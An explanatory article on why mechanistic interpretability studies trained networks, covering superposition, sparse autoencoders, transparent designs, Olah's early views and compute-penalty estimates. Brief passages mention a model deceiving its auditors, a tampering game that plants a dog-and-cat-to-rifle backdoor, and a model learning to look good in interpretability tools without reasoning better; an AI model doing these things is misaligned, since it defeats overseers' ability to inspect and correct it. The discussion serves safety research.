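# Why mechanistic interpretability studies trained neural networks instead of designing transparent ones

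## What is the difference between reading a trained network and building a readable one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms run inside neural networks. Many of its researchers are motivated by AI safety, because a system should be easier to trust or correct when somebody knows how it arrives at its answers. Most researchers in the field study networks that developers have already trained, usually language models. Far fewer design networks to be understandable from the start. People disagree about whether the majority chose well, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a trained network looks like inside.

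### An algorithm that nobody wrote

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the results plus a constant called the bias. Many networks then apply a rule called ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. The weights determine whether a network produces gibberish or fluent prose.

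A large language model can have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody knows how to choose them by hand. Developers instead start with random values and have the network predict the next word in a snippet of text, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the prediction and adjustment repeat trillions of times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers only need to design this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

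Anyone who has a trained network's file can print every weight and record every activation, but a printout of a trillion numbers doesn't explain how the network works.

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers of two alternating kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers, which contain the neurons described above, process each position separately. Each position has a running total that starts as the token's original list, and every layer takes its input from these totals and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the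 total into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream carries the outputs of many more neurons than it has dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have contributed to the stream for every dimension in it.

Most of these networks are also dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero, so each neuron in one layer connects to almost every neuron in the next. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have about a million connections between them, and understanding what a single neuron does requires accounting for about a thousand inputs.

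### Three colours in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation". The term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively chooses a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

In actual networks, features often share neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

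One explanation is that the network has more features to store than neurons to store them in. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three colours. It can give each colour a pair of activations:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

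If we draw these as arrows, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which is as far apart as three arrows on a flat page can be. Both neurons are now polysemantic. When the first neuron is at −0.5, the colour could be green or blue.

To read a colour back out, multiply the current activations, entry by entry, by that colour's own pair and add the results. If red alone is on, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for red is 1, and the readings for green and blue are −0.5 each, although neither is present. Those stray values are interference. ReLU turns them into zeros, and the answer comes out right. Here is what happens as more colours come on:

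| Colours on | Activations | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two colours on, the network still picks out the right pair, at half strength. With all three on, they cancel, and white is indistinguishable from black. So the scheme works only if the colours rarely coincide. If each colour appeared independently in one input out of twenty, all three would coincide in about one input out of 8,000, compared with one in eight if each appeared in half the inputs.

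The superposition hypothesis is that real networks store many more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this on tiny networks with made-up data. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

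In the pentagon, however, neighbouring arrows interfere positively, by about 0.31, and ReLU does not remove positive numbers. A bias of −0.4 lowers every reading, so the 0.31 falls below zero and ReLU removes it, while a true reading of 1 becomes 0.6.

Features can also overlap less as networks grow. For *n* features in *d* neurons, the largest overlap between any two features is at least √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))). For three features in two neurons, this minimum is 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For 4,096 features in 512 neurons, it is about 0.04. Small overlaps still add up when many features are on together, so sparsity matters. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, if the arrows are well spread, a network can almost always identify which features are on as long as the number on at once is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*.

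All this shows that superposition is possible and that it occurs in small networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues think there is ample evidence that it also occurs in working language models, including the readable concepts that researchers have extracted from them. Sharkey and colleagues, however, find it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out.

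### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. For example, a neuron added to the next layer of the colour network could detect purple, meaning red and blue together, with weights of 0.5 and −0.87 on the two colour neurons and a bias of −0.5. Red and blue together give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the neuron fires. Red alone gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as does blue alone, so it doesn't fire. It doesn't fire for green either, alone or with one other colour, because the total is negative.

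The circuit is therefore two connections and a bias, and it works. But someone who looked only at the weights would find "half of the first neuron minus 0.87 of the second", and couldn't recognise that as "red and blue" without already knowing the three colour directions.

Researchers look for those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations using only a few features at a time. Its encoder takes the activations and computes a strength, zero or more, for each of a long list of candidate features. Its decoder multiplies each candidate's direction by its strength and adds the results, which should roughly reproduce the original activations. Training reduces the sum of two penalties. One is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The other grows with the total strength of the active features and is meant to keep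 their number small.

For the colour network, the autoencoder would have two inputs, three candidate features and two outputs. The researcher supplies pairs of activations such as (−0.5, 0.87), with no colour labels. A candidate that points in the green direction rebuilds this pair with a total strength of 1. Candidates that point along the neurons' axes would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. The second penalty therefore favours the colour directions. The researcher then checks which inputs activate each candidate and gives it a label, such as "green".

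Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation records from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a run that produced 4,096 features. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the work by the AI company Anthropic, mentions features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations only approximately, though, so its features leave part of the model unexplained.

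### Two strategies, and a good deal in between

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for post-hoc interpretability. Developers train a model for performance, without regard to whether anyone will understand it, and researchers try to explain it afterwards. A persistent concern is faithfulness, or whether an explanation describes what the model computes or only something similar.

The alternative is to restrict the design or the training so that people can follow the model's workings directly. The result is called a transparent or inherently interpretable model. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines such a model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using three rules about age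 and the number of past crimes. Those rules are the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

A transparent colour network would have three neurons, one for each colour. Its purple neuron would have a weight of 1 from red, 1 from blue and 0 from green, with a bias of −1. Anyone can see from these numbers that it fires when red and blue are both on. This design needs three colour neurons instead of two, and with only two it would have to leave out one colour.

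Language is harder to lay out this way than colour, but people have tried, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys their attempts. Additive models, an old and simple kind, give every input its own curve and sum the results, so a person can plot what each input contributes. Concept bottleneck models force each prediction through a set of concepts that people named in advance. Backpack language models give each word several fixed vectors, which capture its different senses, and compute predictions from a weighted sum of the words' vectors.

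The survey also proposes a test for telling the two strategies apart. In a transparent model, the interpretable parts are part of the computation, so changing one directly changes the output. The three colour neurons pass this test, but an autoencoder's features don't, because they are in a second network and deleting one leaves the original network unchanged. The distinction is less clear in practice, because researchers can also push a model's own activations along a direction that an autoencoder found, and Anthropic reported that this changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

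Plenty of work falls between the two. Some concept bottleneck models have a side channel that lets unnamed information through, which recovers performance but gives up part of the transparency. Other researchers keep the architecture and constrain the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained fairly ordinary transformers while forcing most of the weights to zero. Researchers still have to analyze models like these after training. Sharkey and colleagues point out that even when a network is easy to decompose, researchers have to work out what each part does and then check that they got it right.

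People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, which causes some confusion. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes them as the dominant choice for scaling up language models. Instead of the one large MLP in a standard transformer layer, they have many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights and biases) and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. But almost every weight inside the experts is nonzero, so the model is still dense in its weights by the definition that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use.

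Developers adopted this design mainly to save computation, but it may also make the network a little easier to read, since Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers. The experts don't divide neatly by subject, however. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons that matter most for fields such as medicine or mathematics are spread across experts that serve several fields.

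Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks give four main reasons for not building transparent ones instead. First, they expect transparent models to perform worse and therefore not be competitive, since developers will use a safer design only if it works well enough at a similar cost. Second, they have little control over the architecture of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which a few large developers train. Third, the models that people already use are opaque, and somebody has to check them regardless of what anyone builds next. Fourth, trained networks may contain ideas that no human has had. People could learn these ideas by inspecting a network without letting it act, a proposal known as microscope AI.

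## What did the founders of the field expect to find in trained networks?

People were looking inside networks long before anyone connected the practice with AI safety, and there is no record of the field deciding to read trained networks instead of building transparent ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to the 1980s. It describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to do that. So when people began writing down a safety case for this work, they already had some reason to think that trained networks contained something readable.

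The fullest early version of that case is a second-hand account, Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped start Anthropic. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, warned that the post was an interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed. In the comments, Olah called it "pretty accurate" but gave much of the credit to a circle of researchers around *Distill*, an online journal he had founded. He added that not all of them would agree about safety or strategy, so the post is good evidence of what one influential researcher thought in 2019 but weak evidence of what others thought.

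### Programs that no person could write

Nobody knows how to directly write a program that sorts photographs by subject or translates well, but people can train networks that do both. Olah kept returning to this puzzle in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). He said biologists would fight each other for the right to study an alien organism that could do these things. He also said everybody would have rushed to reverse-engineer a program of unknown origin with the same abilities if it had turned up on the internet in 2012.

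Olah didn't use this to argue against transparent models, but someone easily could. A person who writes three rules for predicting arrests has to know roughly what form a good answer takes. Nobody knew that for vision or translation, and the only working solutions were inside trained networks. The argument is weaker against designs such as weight-sparse models, where training still finds the algorithm and the designer only limits its form.

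Safety was a consideration because testing covers only the cases someone thought of. Olah's example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. About 5% of its last layer dealt with geography, which Olah would not have guessed "in a hundred years". The team also found neurons for almost every characteristic that US discrimination law protects, including pregnancy. Researchers who looked only for what they expected would probably have missed much of this.

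### Four uses for an understood network

Olah gave Hubinger four ways in which understanding networks could make AI safer, and ranked auditing as the most important. Developers would inspect a model before releasing it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out what changed by examining the network's insides, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger noted that auditing could help a lot with ordinary faults, provided the model isn't actively trying to deceive the people inspecting it.

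The next expectation was deliberate design, which means building models from an understanding of why they work. Olah compared the machine learning of the day to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen bridges built that way may not realize what to worry about in a bigger one, but engineers who have seen a proper structural analysis are alarmed by a bridge that lacks one.

Understanding a model would also let developers give it feedback on how it reaches its answers, so training could discourage right answers reached for bad reasons. Olah and several co-authors had warned in an earlier article that a model trained to look good in the researchers' tools may learn to do so without reasoning any better.

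Microscope AI, which means learning from a network without letting it act, was at the bottom of the list. Olah's colleague Nick Cammarata coined the name. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would show users all the linguistic knowledge the system had picked up instead of giving them translations. Olah thought microscopes would probably be outcompeted by agents, AI systems that act on their own, and he mostly counted on the other three benefits.

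### Read first, design later

Deliberate design was therefore a goal from the start, and studying trained models was the way to reach it. Olah wanted machine learning researchers to improve models by finding out why they work, and wanted a large share of researchers to do nothing but catalogue what networks contain. Deliberate design differs from transparency in Rudin's sense, because designers could understand the reasons for their choices and still produce an enormous network that is hard to follow.

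Olah acknowledged that this was far off. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, the team had found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature, which suggested that adding neurons there might make the model better at judging shape. But Olah wrote in the discussion of Hubinger's post that "someone else just went ahead and randomly added a bunch of new layers", tried a dozen other tweaks, and got much better results. Two years later Olah told Wiblin that there were still no very compelling examples of interpretability improving a model. He partly welcomed this, because it meant that the research had not been making AI more capable.

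Some of the reasons researchers now give for studying trained networks were already present in 2019: somebody has to check models before people rely on them, and networks may contain ideas worth learning. Olah also discussed competitiveness, but he used it to explain why microscopes would struggle to compete with agents, and why principled design would struggle to compete with trial and error. Hubinger records no comparison between trained networks and transparent ones.

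The argument that safety researchers have little say over architecture is missing. Olah hoped to change how the whole of machine learning worked. *Distill* was meant to give researchers academic credit for explaining models, and he wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. Researchers who couldn't afford to train the largest models might join in to stay relevant. These efforts suggest that Olah had not given up on influencing how developers build models.

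Olah also had a motive that had little to do with strategy. After almost seven years of wondering what goes on inside neural networks, he said he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

### A program as long as the Linux kernel

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, which a machine can run but people can barely follow. Olah pictured interpretability as the reverse, turning a trained network back into readable code. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the network.

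A commenter on Hubinger's post asked what "faithful" could mean here, since networks do continuous arithmetic and ordinary code works in discrete steps. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, proposed testing whether the readable version could replace the original network with no loss of accuracy, and added that the team had no interest in readable approximations. The sparse autoencoders that came later don't meet this demanding standard, because they rebuild a model's activations only roughly.

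Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked the comparison out in more detail:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Variable | Feature |
| Current state | Activations of a layer |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Compiled binary | Weights and biases |
| Source code | None; researchers want to recover something like it |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A binary comes from source code that a person wrote, so a readable version must have existed. But training produces weights directly from a goal, so there may be no readable version to find. Part of Olah's answer was that "source code" needn't look like a programming language. Once researchers know what the features are, the weights themselves are the code. For example, if a car detector looks for windows above wheels, that description is already simple enough.

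The ambition behind this was to claim that a model would never deliberately do a given harmful thing, because it had no features that could take part in doing it. Olah called the aim "wild". To make such a claim, researchers would have to find every relevant feature, including any that activate very rarely.

The amount of work was also daunting. When Olah spoke to Wiblin, the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Repeated patterns could reduce the work. Many neurons that detect curves are rotated copies of one another, so researchers who understand one can understand the rest with almost no extra work. This made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler. Olah also thought it wasn't crazy to imagine a thousand people auditing an important model.

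### Would better models be easier to read?

Olah liked to use a graph, which Hubinger reproduced, that plots how easily people can understand a model against how strong the model is. The line starts high because the simplest models, such as a linear regression, amount to a short list of coefficients. It then falls because, in Olah's theory, middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger networks can form the proper concepts, so the theory has the line rising again until about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected it to fall once more, as models moved on to concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

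If the rising stretch is real, better models become easier to understand without anybody designing them to be, so there is less reason to design transparent ones. The final fall would come late enough for interpretability to remain useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger suspected that people with AI assistance might be able to understand even the alien concepts.

The main evidence in 2019 was that InceptionV1 seemed to have clearer concepts than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. Olah later mentioned a study in which networks trained on more varied data had more interpretable features. The colour network from earlier shows one way this could happen, because with a third neuron it would no longer have to mix its colours. But a larger network can also learn more useful features, so it may still have just as many per neuron. Olah told Wiblin that nobody knew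 whether polysemantic neurons would disappear in very large models.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well more than 1,900 people could interpret individual units (roughly, neurons) in nine vision networks. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The networks ranged from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

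When people were shown real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers would have to design models explicitly for interpretability.

The study left out AlexNet, so Olah's original comparison may still hold. It also scored neurons one at a time, so a network with clear features spread across many neurons would score badly. Still, it is the most direct test of whether image models become easier to interpret as they become more capable, and individual neurons did not get clearer.

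Daniel Filan raised a different problem in a later review of Hubinger's post. Even if a network uses concepts that people would understand, people may not be able to recover those concepts from its parts. Humans have many concepts that other humans understand easily, but neuroscientists still can't identify them from a brain's wiring.

### Curves, dog heads and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned the general optimism into three testable claims. They proposed that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. They presented these claims as deliberately speculative, noting that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839 and got one of them badly wrong.

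Their best-supported example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at its own angle. When the team rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next began to fire. The team found from the weights that each neuron adds signals from simpler curve detectors that lie along the curve and have a similar orientation, and subtracts signals from those with the opposite orientation. They then set the weights by hand, using only this explanation, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

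Some findings were more surprising. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which suppress each other, and only then combines the two. It could have detected dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout instead. The team also found neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps locate an object's edge against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had anticipated such a feature, though it made sense once they saw it.

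The findings about cars were less encouraging. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and saw that it could cause a lot of trouble, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections to untangle. They hoped to "unfold" such a network into a larger one with pure features, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders later attempted. They also suggested training networks that had no polysemantic neurons in the first place, so one of the field's founding essays already proposed changing how networks are trained.

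### Does one network explain another?

Universality matters because reading a network by hand takes so long. If the same circuits form in different networks, researchers can reuse what they learn, perhaps in something like a periodic table of features, instead of starting over with each new model.

In 2020 the team called its evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image models, including some trained on different pictures. They thought universality was probably true, but that circuits research could survive without it by concentrating on a few socially important models and hoping that those "stop changing every year". Some later writers consider universality more important. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, calls it a fundamental premise, without which efforts to understand language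 models would be practically doomed.

Later evidence favours a weaker version of the universality claim. Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, had seemed to learn quite different circuits for the same sums. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that these networks share an underlying geometry, so universality may still hold.

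*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests that two training runs learn the same features only up to a rotation. A second colour network might store red as (0, 1), green as (−0.87, −0.5) and blue as (0.87, −0.5). This is the same triangle after a quarter turn, but all the coordinates are different. On this view, tools that work on activations should transfer between models fairly well once someone has found the rotation, but explanations tied to particular weights should transfer less well, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read circuits directly from the weights.

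### From images to language

Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared their task to turning a complicated program binary back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of powerful models not yet built. The models they studied had at most two layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers.

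Their main discovery was a circuit that continues repeated text. An attention layer contains several heads, which work independently. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and has now reached "Ada" again:

1. A head in the first layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came just before.
2. A head in the second layer searches for positions that follow an earlier "Ada", and finds "Lovelace".
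3. That head raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

The second-layer head is called an induction head, and it is one of the better examples of universality. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that induction heads appear in models of various sizes, develop in similar ways during training, and tend to occupy similar relative positions.

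Elhage and colleagues had much less success with the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They found few neurons there that they could interpret. Olah later suggested that language was harder than vision because language models have a vast number of rare features to store, which encourages superposition. Vertical edges are everywhere in photographs, while Olah's own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens of text, or once in a billion.

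By 2023 Olah thought that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would depend largely on solving superposition. His colleagues at Anthropic had already tried changing the network itself, with an activation function called Softmax Linear Units meant to make fewer features overlap.

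## Does the "bitter lesson" mean that a transparent model would lose?

Researchers who change a network to make it more readable, as Anthropic did with Softmax Linear Units, risk making it perform worse. One influential reason to expect worse performance comes from a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem, mainly because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same. If they did, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, but far more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends.

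Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through vast numbers of moves with special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they complained that people didn't play by searching that way. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, but its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

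In the 1970s, DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Researchers also once wrote vision programs that looked for edges or for shapes called generalized cylinders. Neural networks that learn their own features now do much better.

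Sutton thinks that in each case, adding human knowledge was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off until somebody scaled up search or learning. His four well-chosen examples cover a good part of the history of AI, though they don't prove a law.

### From chess to safety

The essay doesn't discuss interpretability or safety. To get from it to a case against transparent models, people need an argument like this:

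1. A transparent design constrains what a model can compute or how it can learn.
2. Constraints cost performance.
3. Developers adopt whatever performs best for the money.
4. Therefore, safety work on uncompetitive designs doesn't reach the models that matter.

Sutton's history bears only on premise 2. Gao and colleagues, who built OpenAI's weight-sparse models, rely on premises 2 and 3, but they argue from measured costs rather than from Sutton. They found that sparser weights made a model of a given size less capable, and they describe their models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy", so developers are unlikely ever to pretrain frontier models this way.

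Olah relied on premise 3 when he predicted that agents would outcompete microscopes, although he was comparing two uses of a network, not two designs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), comes close to premise 2 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that developers mostly harness intelligence by training a predictor on a huge amount of data, a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than designing something from scratch. This describes what has worked so far and doesn't show that a more readable process would fail. Rudin rejects premise 2 outright, based mainly on evidence from problems with a modest number of meaningful inputs, such as criminal records.

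### What a hundredfold penalty would mean

Language models are usually compared by their pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it after the first three words. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens.

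Some of this loss will never go away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A common formula for the rest, the reducible loss, is

L = A·C^(−α)

where C is the compute used in training (the number of arithmetic operations), A is a constant, and α sets how quickly more compute helps. Suppose that α is 0.05 and that a transparent design needs 100 times as much compute as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. Both numbers are only illustrations. With equal compute, the transparent model does as well as an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the compute, so its reducible loss is 100^0.05 = 1.26 times as high, or 26% higher.

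That figure is easier to judge as a delay. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that the compute behind frontier models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log 5 = 2.9 years, which is how far the transparent model trails. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of four to six for the yearly growth, and at fourfold the delay is 3.3 years.

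| Extra compute needed | Extra reducible loss at equal compute | Delay if compute grows 4× a year | Delay if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 12% | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 100× | 26% | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000× | 41% | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |

A developer couldn't close a 100-fold gap just by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

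The calculation assumes the same penalty at every scale, which favors transparent models more than Sutton's argument does. If human knowledge helps early and then holds a system back, the transparent design should have a smaller α. Suppose the two designs perform equally at 10^20 operations, but α is 0.05 for the ordinary one and 0.045 for the transparent one. To match the ordinary design at 10^26 operations, the transparent one needs 4.6 times as much compute, which puts it about a year behind, and the gap keeps widening as compute grows.

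An improvement can also do little or even harm in small models but help in large ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. So an experiment on small models could make a transparent design look either better or worse than it would be at the frontier.

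### Would a new design inherit the frontier's gains?

Developers also improve their data and training methods every year. A transparent design's penalty stays about the same if those improvements carry over to it, but grows if they work only on standard architectures.

Frontier models have lately been improving fast. In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before that date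 and by about 17% a year after it.

Steady growth in compute can't easily explain this. Under the formula above, each fivefold increase in compute removes about 8% of the remaining reducible loss, so the yearly falls should get smaller. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and caught up on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the bend is a measurement artifact, but doubts it.

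A transparent design would benefit from extra compute as much as an ordinary one, apart from its fixed penalty. It would probably benefit from better data too, but it might not benefit from tricks that depend on the details of a dense transformer. OpenAI's chart doesn't separate these causes, and Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Until somebody does that, we know from the METR finding how fast a rival design would have to improve, but not how much of that improvement would come without work on the design itself.

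Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of better data and better recipes in small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, while six years of better recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding them up explained 88% of the variation in scores.

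This is encouraging for transparent models, because it suggests that most of the gains don't depend on the recipe. A design that was 100 times less efficient in 2019 and received only the data gains would have been 370 times less efficient by 2025. Without the data gains, it would have fallen much further behind. However, all the recipes were for fairly conventional language models, and none was for a transparent one. Patel and Han also warn that better recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they kept the runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Developers of an unusual architecture would have to solve those problems again, and experiments on small models wouldn't reveal them.

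Competitiveness also depends on more than pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to do things such as write code and solve science problems. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

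Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So OpenAI's newest model in late 2025 had roughly the pretraining loss of a model from 2023, and nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. That is about the delay a hundredfold penalty would cause, and OpenAI stayed in business. The comparison somewhat understates the disadvantage of transparent models, because a model has to produce a lot of text during reinforcement learning. A design that takes a lot of compute to run, as weight-sparse models do, would incur the penalty again at that stage.

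### Rules, leads and models that nobody deploys

Sutton objected to people building their own discoveries into a system. Concept bottleneck models are a clear example, because people choose their concepts by hand. If the best way to predict text uses concepts that nobody has named, a strict concept bottleneck model can't use them, however much compute it gets.

Forcing most weights to zero is different, because it doesn't tell the network which features to learn. Sutton accepts some constraints of this general kind. He says that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. For a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, a dense layer with one neuron per pixel would have 100 million weights. With a filter of three by three pixels, each neuron connects to only nine pixels, and all the neurons share the same nine weights.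 This constrains the network far more than sparsity alone, yet networks with convolution beat the hand-designed systems.

Convolution succeeded partly because it saves computation, but weight sparsity wastes it, at least as Gao and colleagues impose it. The bitter lesson is therefore a good reason to doubt models made of human concepts. For other constraints, people have to measure how much they reduce performance or increase computation, and the results for transparent language models vary a good deal.

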